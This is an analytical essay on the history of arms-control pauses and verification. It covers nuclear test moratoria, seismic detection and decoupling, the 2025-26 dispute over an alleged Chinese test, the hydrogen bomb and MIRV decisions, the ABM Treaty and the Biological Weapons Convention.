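Gorbachev's approach was close to Osgood's, and he extended the pause several times although the United States did not pause its own tests. He also made a concession on inspection, the issue that had blocked a complete ban in 1963. In December 1985 he wrote to President Reagan that if the United States joined the halt, its inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve suspicions of cheating. According to Time, the administration had dismissed the pause as propaganda but now began to listen. It still refused to join, and when Gorbachev extended the pause to the end of 1986, the State Department repeated that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

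Reagan's officials refused to stop testing because they believed that a country relying on nuclear deterrence had to keep testing its weapons, largely regardless of what the Soviet Union was testing. The laboratories also wanted tests for new warheads and missile defence research. The administration distrusted Soviet compliance as well, and a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons was still stuck in the Senate because of arguments over Soviet cheating.

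The pause became harder to defend in Moscow. By August 1986 Gorbachev seemed concerned to reassure the Soviet public and military that it would not endanger the country, according to FBIS (1986), the American service that monitored foreign media. That December, Soviet officials sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a secret memo recommending that testing resume, which is reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). They argued that the pause had brought great political benefits, but that the United States had held 23 tests in the meantime and waiting longer might harm Soviet security.

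The Soviet government then announced that it would test after the first American explosion of 1987, which came on 3 February. The Soviet Union tested on 26 February. Shortly before the test, it told American scientists to switch off the instruments they were running at its main test site, according to NZPA's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. A Soviet general, Gely Batenin, said the United States had conducted 26 tests during the pause, four of them unannounced. He denied that the pause had weakened his country but admitted that it had nearly upset the military balance, as The Christian Science Monitor's *End to Soviet test ban* reported.

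The pause failed to stop American testing, but it did put American seismometers at a Soviet test site, and by September 1987 the two governments had agreed to open talks on testing. It also helped American opponents of testing. In *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a Heritage Foundation paper defending the tests, Owens (1987) noted a bill in Congress to cut off money for any test above one kiloton. Congress stopped American testing in 1992.

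### Why the next pauses held

Gorbachev announced a new one-year pause on 5 October 1991 as part of his response to President George H. W. Bush, who had just withdrawn thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev had also lost the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, which Kazakhstan's president had closed in August after local protests. The last Soviet test had taken place a year before the announcement.

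Bush did not match the pause. France suspended its own tests in April 1992, and that autumn Congress attached a nine-month halt to a spending bill. Bush disliked the halt, but a month before the presidential election he signed the bill, which also funded a giant particle collider in Texas. The United States conducted its last test on 23 September 1992. The law allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly for safety, and prohibited testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt and conducted none of the 15 tests.

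When other countries tested during this period, the United States did not respond with tests of its own. After China tested in October 1993, Clinton ordered preparations for American tests but went no further. France held six more tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China held its last announced test in July 1996. By then both had largely finished the work they wanted to do before a ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, however small, opened for signature that September. Pressure from countries without nuclear weapons helped bring about the treaty. In 1995 they had agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they forgo such weapons, on the understanding that test-ban talks would finish by 1996, according to a joint statement in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing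 and the CTBT* (2026).

The end of the Cold War is the most likely reason that a testing pause worked in 1992 after one failed in 1985. The United States had stopped producing new warheads, so it had much less to test, and the Soviet Union, on the verge of collapse, was no longer a frightening rival. Domestic politics decided the timing, since Bush would have continued testing if the choice had been his alone.

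Better detection is a weaker explanation for the pauses. The treaty's monitoring network did not exist in 1992, so each side relied on its own instruments when the pauses began. Reagan had also rejected an earlier proposal to halt testing, even though it came with an offer to admit inspectors.

Substitutes for testing mostly came after the pause began. The American programme, known as stockpile stewardship, combines computer models with data from old tests and with subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Clinton's government built it up after testing had stopped, and the heads of the weapons laboratories accepted a total ban partly because the programme came with it. The programme helps to explain why the pause has lasted. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found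 the United States better able to maintain its weapons without tests than experts had expected ten years earlier.

### Seventeen days in May 1998

India and Pakistan had never signed the treaty. India had tested once, in 1974. In March 1998 a Hindu nationalist party that wanted an open nuclear arsenal came to power in India, and the country announced three explosions on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered aid if Pakistan did not test. Pakistan announced five explosions on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May.

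Pakistan had little military need to respond so quickly. Other governments already believed that it could build a bomb, and India had taken its untested weapons into account for years. But Sharif, like Kennedy in September 1961, was under pressure to act. The public demanded an answer, and Indian ministers were taking a harder line on Kashmir, which both countries claim.

India and Pakistan have not tested nuclear weapons since their exchange of tests in May 1998. Both came under sanctions, and each declared a pause. By then each had shown that it had the bomb, and further tests would have added much less. North Korea is the only country to have announced nuclear tests since, with six between 2006 and 2017.

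### How the treaty's network detects explosions

Seismologists abroad recorded India's first tests clearly but found no signal from those of 13 May, whose combined yield India put at less than a kiloton. The treaty's International Monitoring System is still weakest at detecting small explosions. It has 307 working facilities out of a planned 337, according to its operator in Vienna, CTBTO (2026). Seismometers record tremors from underground blasts, hydrophones pick up sound in the oceans and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched waves in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

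Detection of an underground test usually starts with a seismometer. Software compares the average strength of ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one, and flags a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. Many stations are arrays of instruments spread over several kilometres. Combining their records strengthens a signal relative to background noise, ideally by the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 instruments give a fourfold gain. A data centre then searches for signals at different stations that could have come from the same place and time, and analysts review the result.

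After detecting a tremor, analysts must work out what caused it. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault and produces relatively more shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Radioactive gas is better evidence that an explosion was nuclear. The National Research Council judged that the monitoring network might detect escaping radioactive xenon from at least half of tests near one kiloton or larger.

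The network can reliably identify tests of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Below that level, it registers many events that it cannot identify. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told diplomats in Geneva that the network was never meant to work alone. The treaty also provides for consultations and on-site inspections (Floyd, 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). An inspection would probably find evidence of a test above about 100 tons if the inspectors knew where to look and the host did not obstruct them.

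No one can order such an inspection, because the treaty is not in force. To enter into force, it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China and Russia remain signatories, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin presented the withdrawal as matching the American position.

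### Firing in a cavity

A state that wants to hide a test can also muffle it. An explosion packed tightly into rock spends much of its energy melting and deforming the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity the energy mostly raises the pressure of the gas inside. The walls flex and spring back, and the waves are much weaker. Specialists call this decoupling. The evidence on how well it works is thin, and the National Research Council relied on these cases:

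| Explosion | Yield | Surroundings | Signal reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, United States, 1966 | 380 tons | Salt, cavity about 17 metres in radius | about 70 |
| Azgir, Soviet Union, 1976 | 8,000 to 10,000 tons | Salt, cavity about 37 metres in radius | 12 to 15 |
| Chemical explosions | up to about 10 tons | Hard rock | 20 to 40 |

The explosion at Azgir was too big for its cavity, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Fully muffling a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 25 metres in radius, which means removing some 65,000 cubic metres of salt or rock without anyone noticing. Hard rock is more difficult to excavate than salt, and it has cracks that can leak radioactive gas. A cavity also muffles high frequencies less well, and nearby stations record those best.

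The National Research Council therefore thought that a state cheating carefully in hard rock would count on reducing a test's apparent yield by a factor of only 10 to 20, and would stay below 500 tons. At a factor of 20, a 300-ton test looks like a 15-ton one, far below what the network can identify. These constraints limit cheating but still leave it useful, because tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can help a state improve weapon designs and try out compact warheads, according to the council's report.

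### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025, President Trump wrote that because of "other countries testing programs" he had instructed the Department of War (his name for the Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but these are delivery systems, and the tests involved no nuclear explosion. The Department of Energy, not the Defense Department, is responsible for explosive nuclear tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the arms-control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, went through the officials' explanations and could not work out what the order meant.

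Four days later energy secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would be "non-critical explosions" of a weapon's other parts, according to Losey's *Experts* (2025). The United States has held subcritical experiments for decades. Putin nevertheless told his officials in early November to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. Russia's position has been conditional since then. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said on 15 November 2026 that Russia would have to take adequate measures in response if the United States or others tested, according to *Ульянов* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT.

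On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms-control official, accused China of holding a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and of using decoupling to hide them. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the treaty, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests, and urged the five recognised nuclear powers to recommit to their pause. If the charge is right, the violation became public more than five and a half years after it happened, though American intelligence may have known much sooner.

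Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. Yeaw saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported. The treaty organisation then confirmed that its network had registered two tiny events that day, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak signals are rough. The organisation said it could not tell what had caused the events. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found wave patterns that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and would neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

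By the National Research Council's figures, a fully muffled one-kiloton test at Azgir would have registered at magnitude 2.4, the same as about 14 tons exploded in solid ground. A test ten times larger would have registered at 3.4. On that scale, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 30 tons in solid ground, or 300 to 600 tons muffled by a factor of 10 to 20. These estimates are crude and could be wrong by a factor of several, because the rock at Lop Nur is different. The American account is physically plausible, but so is an ordinary explosion of a few tens of tons.

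Other attempts to determine whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020 have also been largely inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They thought the site's geology suited decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but the National Research Council found no thick salt there.

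In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the network's data for signals resembling known events in the region. The search found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin listed one. Most fell within a nine-hour stretch of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst has yet reviewed these automatic detections, but they give an idea of how much ordinary activity could mask a small test.

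*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that the United States had carried out an experiment with chemical explosives, meant to help it detect the kind of testing it accuses China of. The experiment is probably part of a non-nuclear series at the Nevada test site that compares explosions in solid ground with partly and fully muffled ones. The first in the series, in October 2023, used 16.3 metric tons of explosive, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

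By early December 2026, none of the three countries had openly resumed explosive testing.

### Who would gain from new tests

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has argued for testing by saying that nuclear conflict is less likely "if you know what you have and make sure it operates properly". Yeaw said that the United States is left at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it holds back while China and Russia test in secret, according to Briefly's *U.S. offers more details on claim China conducted secret nuclear weapons test*. His argument, which again reflects the fear of the sucker's payoff, is better than Hegseth's because American scientists can already check the stockpile without explosions.

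Opponents reply that rivals would learn more from a new round of testing than the United States would. The United States has held 1,054 nuclear tests, against China's 45 announced ones, and has the best data and computer models. The National Research Council thought that nuclear powers could probably modify weapons without testing if they stayed within the range of designs they had already tested. That range is widest for the country with the most tests. The council also expected very small tests to be of limited value to the United States but of some benefit to Russia. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, expects an American test to set off a chain of others.

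Opponents of renewed American testing have the stronger case on full-scale tests. If China has been testing secretly, it has had to keep the explosions small, and an open American test would free it to try larger ones. But their argument also lends some support to the suspicion that China is cheating. A pause that preserves an American lead is worth less to China, as it was to the Soviet Union in 1961, which gives China more reason to cheat. However, Russia and China have both modernised their arsenals during the pause, which suggests that they can get much of what they want without testing.

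Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the nuclear powers agree on a definition of a test and visit one another's sites. If that fails, they propose allowing monitored tests below roughly 500 tons. Visits would address Yeaw's complaint more directly than American tests would, because they could reveal whether China is cheating. But Lop Nur is a secretive military site, and China would have to accept that visitors might learn about the rest of its nuclear programme there.

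## Weapons that might have been stopped before testing: the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads

When the 1958 testing pause began, both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs, so the pause could only slow improvements to them. A ban is easier in one respect if it comes before a weapon works, because nobody has to give anything up. The United States had two chances to seek such a ban, on the hydrogen bomb between 1949 and 1952 and on missiles with multiple warheads around 1970. In both cases developers could not rely on the weapon without tests that a rival could watch from outside.

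### The advice of October 1949

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. American physicists had discussed the idea since 1942, but it had never been a high priority. That changed after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a "quantum jump" to keep the United States ahead. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort.

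The advisers met at the end of the month under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. None of the eight present supported the proposal. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) still recommended studying how to produce more fissile material, putting more work into battlefield weapons and developing "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. The superbomb seemed different because once designers had made it work, they could enlarge it without limit by adding cheap deuterium. The committee expected a weapon some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years.

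Members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on what the Soviet Union did. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. They argued that an American superbomb would not deter the Soviet Union from developing its own, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if Moscow used one. They also hoped the American example would help limit war, but gave no reason to expect Stalin to follow it.

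The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted President Truman to condemn the weapon and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. This would have left the United States free to respond if the Soviet Union went ahead. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Fermi had reluctantly concluded that his country would then have to build the bomb. Fermi testified in 1954 that he had thought "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

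### Why a test would have exposed a violation

Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work without inspectors, for reasons the committee's technical section explains. Only a full test could show whether a design would work, and a developer might need many. An explosion of that size in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris across borders. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, American instruments had just detected the much smaller Soviet test of August, using a system that was ready barely in time.

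The United States could not have detected secret calculations and design work this way, so the Soviet Union might have broken the pledge for years without being discovered. But the United States would have discovered the violation before it produced a usable weapon. The device for the first American test, in 1952, weighed around 80 tons, and officials planning the test expected to need about 18 months after a success to put weapons into the stockpile. In the terms of the repeated game, the victim could have responded before the cheat gained a lead.

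The pledge would also have needed to define which weapons it forbade. Boosted bombs burn some fusion fuel, and the committee strongly favoured them, subject to a test already planned for 1951. In 1952 the United States exploded a 500-kiloton bomb that used no fusion, and the first Soviet bomb to use fusion, in 1953, had a yield of about 400 kilotons. A limit on yield alone would therefore not have separated the permitted weapons from the forbidden ones. Scientists could detect fusion from the debris, but the two governments would still have had to agree on how much fusion to allow.

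### Truman's decision

The commission split three to two against the superbomb. In a memorandum to Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission (1949) acknowledged that it could not settle the question. Truman turned to a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who opposed the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would produce Soviet restraint.

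On 31 January 1950 the three recommended that Truman go ahead. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told they could, and said there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Bundy, who had advised Kennedy, examined these events in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. He thought Truman had chosen correctly between a crash programme and unilateral renunciation, but objected that nobody had offered him a third option, a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests that would have allowed theoretical work to continue. Fermi and Rabi had come very close to proposing such a ban, but there is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate, and they did not lobby for it. Secrecy limited the debate to a small group, while advocates of the bomb pressed their case in Congress and the Pentagon. Oppenheimer had also warned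 a State Department official that any plan less strict than the existing American proposal for international control would cause too much dissent to be approved in time.

Bundy had a personal interest in the missed alternative because in 1952 he became secretary to a State Department panel on disarmament, whose members included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested in May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The United States could then tell whether Moscow kept its word without inspecting Soviet territory. John Ferguson of the policy planning staff objected that a deal without inspection would undermine the American argument that verification had to come first.

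Bush presented this only as an illustration, but he later took the case for a standstill as far as Acheson, who would not try to stop a project with so much momentum. The United States exploded its first true superbomb, Mike, on 1 November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons.

Stalin might well have refused a standstill because it would have preserved a large American lead. The United States had around 300 atomic bombs by the end of 1950, and the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States never offered one, so this remains a guess.

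### How dangerous waiting would have been

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the advisers had been right that the United States could safely hold back. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and his book *The Advisors*, he imagined two worlds in which the United States gave up the superbomb in 1950 and the Soviet Union kept developing it. In both, the Soviet test of August 1953 alarms the US government into starting a crash programme. York did not count the device tested that August as a superbomb, because its design could not be scaled up without limit.

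| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the Soviet Union would have led by about five months. York thought this too short to matter, because deploying a significant number of weapons takes years after a first test, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce them. In the meantime, the United States would have had its atomic stockpile and the 500-kiloton bomb.

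The more hopeful alternative assumes that the Soviet Union needed an American success to spur it on. York suggested that Soviet scientists had learned from Mike that a better design existed, and perhaps something about the design from its fallout. Historians have since been able to check this against Russian archives. German Goncharov, a physicist at the Soviet weapons laboratory, gives the fullest account, which according to Holloway shows that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike.

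A later American test had the effect that York attributed to Mike. In early 1954 Soviet designers abandoned one approach as hopeless, while a government order still committed them to another that led nowhere. They were already looking for a two-stage design, in which an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel, but doubted they could make it work. News of the 15-megaton American Bravo test of 1 March then convinced them that an effective method existed, according to Goncharov in *The Race Accelerates*. By the end of April they had found the principle the Americans were using, which is to compress the fuel with radiation from the first explosion. They tested a bomb based on it on 22 November 1955.

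York was therefore probably right that American tests sped up the Soviet superbomb, though he picked the wrong test. It is harder to judge how much longer the Soviets would have taken without those tests, because they had begun looking for a two-stage design before Mike, and their capable physicists might have found one without help.

The archives offer less support for the hope that American restraint would have stopped Soviet work altogether. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* shows that the Soviet government ordered research on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before the American debate. The order followed documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow. The American work had low priority, but according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took the documents as proof of an intensive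 effort. Almost twenty months after the Soviet order, Truman in turn reacted to a Soviet programme about which he had no information.

Truman's announcement quickened Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, had made no new administrative decisions on the weapon since a conference in June 1949. Within four days of the announcement, a high-level committee was discussing how to speed up the work, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered a one-megaton bomb by 1954. But the Soviet laboratory also had its own reasons for wanting the weapon. In July 1950 its scientific council considered an atomic bomb of several hundred kilotons and decided it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, which promised almost unlimited energy.

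Andrei Sakharov, who had joined the Soviet project in 1948, was sure that nothing would have changed Stalin's mind. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and would have tried to exploit it. Sakharov was a junior scientist in 1950 and did not attend the meetings where they made such decisions, but the dates in the archives are consistent with his view. His view is a strong objection to the position of most of the advisers, who relied on the power of example, but a weaker one to Fermi and Rabi's pledge, which took the possibility of Soviet cheating into account.

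Both of York's alternatives assume that the Soviet Union presses on, so his argument about safety does not depend on Stalin's good faith. In The New York Review of Books, Bundy accepted the argument on technical grounds but not political ones. A president who had renounced the bomb would have suffered badly at home after an apparent Soviet breakthrough, even if the country had been in no danger. A mutual ban would have reduced that risk, because a Soviet test would then have broken a promise and given the president an obvious reason to respond.

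### Several warheads on one missile

The second opportunity concerned how bombs are delivered. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. After the main rocket burns out, a small guided stage called a bus continues through space, adjusting its speed and direction before releasing each warhead. An older system, which the United States had deployed on submarines in 1964, scattered three warheads around one target.

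American planners wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm the missile defence the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. They also wanted to cover more targets without buying more missiles, since McNamara had limited the main land-based force to 1,000.

MIRVs were dangerous because they could give an advantage to whoever attacked first. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it 80 percent of the time. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 has none left, while the victim still has about 200. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo using only 667 missiles. About 40 of the victim's missiles survive, and the attacker keeps 333, carrying roughly 1,000 warheads. Early MIRVs were not accurate enough for this, and such an attack could not reach submarines at sea. But more accurate MIRVs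 would create the kind of first-strike advantage that makes Jervis's security dilemma severe.

A ban on flight tests was the practical way to stop MIRVs. Satellites could count silos and submarines but could not see how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone, and factories could assemble MIRVs out of sight. Flight tests were much harder to hide, because each side tracked the other's missiles with radar, ships and radio receivers, and could observe the bus, the stage that carries the warheads, manoeuvring and releasing them. No military would trust such a complicated device without many test flights. Once those flights were over, only an inspector who looked inside the missiles could confirm that a country had not deployed MIRVs.

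The United States first flew both of its MIRV missiles, the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon, on 16 August 1968. President Johnson was about to announce talks with the Soviet Union on limiting strategic weapons, but by 21 August Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia and the talks were called off. They did not open until November 1969, under President Nixon, and the missile tests continued in the meantime.

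Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, campaigned from 1969 for a mutual halt to the flight tests. The Nixon administration worried that it might already be too late. The Soviet Union had been testing a large missile with three warheads. American intelligence analysts disagreed about whether the warheads could hit separate targets, but the Defense Department treated them as a serious threat to American silos. On 9 April 1970 the Senate passed a broadened version of Brooke's resolution by 72 votes to 6. The nonbinding resolution asked Nixon to propose that both sides immediately suspend further deployment of strategic weapons.

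The two governments exchanged proposals on MIRVs in Vienna that spring. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment, with on-site inspection, but allowed production. The United States could have kept making a system it had been testing for nearly two years, while the Soviet Union could not have tested one. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so Moscow could have caught up through tests. It included no inspectors, so nobody could have checked the ban on production.

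The United States began deploying the Minuteman III in June and dropped the subject that summer. The Soviet Union flight-tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them on much larger missiles by the middle of the decade. The biggest eventually carried up to ten warheads. By the late 1970s American officials feared that these missiles could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world of missiles with multiple warheads.

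The best time for a ban was before August 1968, when neither side had flight-tested a MIRV and a ban would have held both back about equally. By 1970 a ban would have preserved an American lead. The Soviet Union might have rejected a test ban even without the American demand for inspection, but the United States never proposed one without it.

### Why defences were easier to limit

The same negotiations produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972. The defences it limited were designed to track incoming warheads with large radars and destroy them with nuclear-armed interceptors. The treaty banned any defence of a whole country. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per side. The treaty also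 banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side would verify compliance through its national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

Radars made this kind of verification possible. A nationwide defence needs enormous radars, which take years to build and are visible to satellites. In 1983 American satellites detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the borders where the treaty allowed new early-warning radars. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to take it down before it had ever gone into operation.

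Neither side had much to lose by limiting missile defences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had told Johnson and McNamara that defence was moral and attack immoral, but Soviet leaders later decided that limiting defences was more urgent than limiting offensive weapons. They had only 64 interceptors around Moscow and feared that American technology would win a race. In the United States, Nixon's proposed defence, Safeguard, survived a tied vote in the Senate in August 1969. Many scientists thought that an attacker could defeat it cheaply with decoys or extra warheads. The United States opened its single Safeguard site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it within months. MIRVs, by contrast, were cheap and effective, and the United States was ahead in developing them.

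McNamara's account of action and reaction fits the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty well, since limiting defences on both sides should have removed one reason to build more warheads. But the United States kept deploying MIRVs after the treaty had removed the threat they were meant to overcome. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet number grew even faster.

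Supporters of MIRVs could call them insurance in case the Soviet Union broke out of the treaty. That was a reasonable argument for keeping the technology ready, but hardly for deploying thousands of extra warheads when Moscow had 64 interceptors. The demand to cover more targets and the momentum of a successful programme explain the numbers better. Soviet deployment came five years after the American one, so it is easier to interpret as a reaction, though the Soviet military probably wanted MIRVs anyway. A race to build missile defences might have pushed both countries' warhead totals higher.

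### The end of the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and states such as North Korea. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force.

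Russia's public explanation became much harsher. On 1 March 2018 Putin presented the Sarmat heavy missile, the Avangard manoeuvring hypersonic glider, and the nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo that Russia would test in October 2025. All are meant to get around or overwhelm missile defences. He described them as a response to the American withdrawal and the defences that followed.

The American defence of 2018 was too small to require such an answer. It had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, against more than 1,400 deployed Russian strategic warheads. Russian planners had more reason to worry about its future growth, which no treaty now limited. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for interceptors in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had banned.

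The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 cannot fully explain Avangard, which grew out of Soviet research in the 1980s, when the treaty was still in force. That research was largely a response to President Reagan's plans for a missile defence in space. The withdrawal gave the Soviet designers' successors a stronger case for funding and a public justification for weapons they already wanted.

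## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

On 25 November 1969, while his administration was preparing to deploy MIRVs, President Nixon announced that the United States would no longer make or use biological weapons, which spread disease through bacteria, viruses and other organisms. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. Less than three years later, both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons worldwide. The treaty had no inspectors to enforce it, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

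### Why Nixon did not wait for Moscow

Nixon said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that the decision came out of the first full review of the subject in more than 15 years. Officials found that germs made poor weapons for a country like the United States. The germs take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army. Wind and sunlight affect them unpredictably, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own side. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favoured giving it up.

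The United States could also deter a biological attack because it could respond with nuclear weapons. Nixon had no general objection to retaliating in kind, and the National Security Council order that put his decision into effect, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons for that purpose. Twenty years earlier, most of Oppenheimer's committee had argued unsuccessfully that atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to a Soviet superbomb, but a very similar argument succeeded in 1969.

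Officials also feared that biological weapons would spread. Few countries could afford nuclear weapons, but many could grow bacteria, and American research was showing them how. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that secret American field trials had demonstrated how many people such weapons could kill. On this reading, Nixon's renunciation was partly a misleading message to poorer countries that biological weapons were not worth the trouble. The two accounts are compatible, because a weapon that adds little to a nuclear arsenal may be very attractive to a state without one, so the United States stood to gain if everybody gave it up. The government also faced criticism at home and abroad for using herbicides in Vietnam, and the announcement earned it some goodwill for little sacrifice.

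All this made the sucker's payoff look tolerable to Washington.

Nixon's order limited the American programme to defensive work such as immunisation, but still allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs needed to plan defences. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce. The army destroyed its stocks over the next two years while reporters watched.

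### What the convention bans

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty to cover both biological and chemical weapons but changed its position in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

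Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up the weapons and equipment for delivering them. Whether holding a germ or toxin is legal therefore depends on the purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, but not to put them in a bomb. Quantity helps to show the purpose, since vaccine research needs very little and tons of dried anthrax have no peaceful use.

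According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's research ban and its provisions for on-site verification. The British checks were modest and dealt mainly with complaints that someone had used biological weapons. Under the final text, a state that suspects a violation can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

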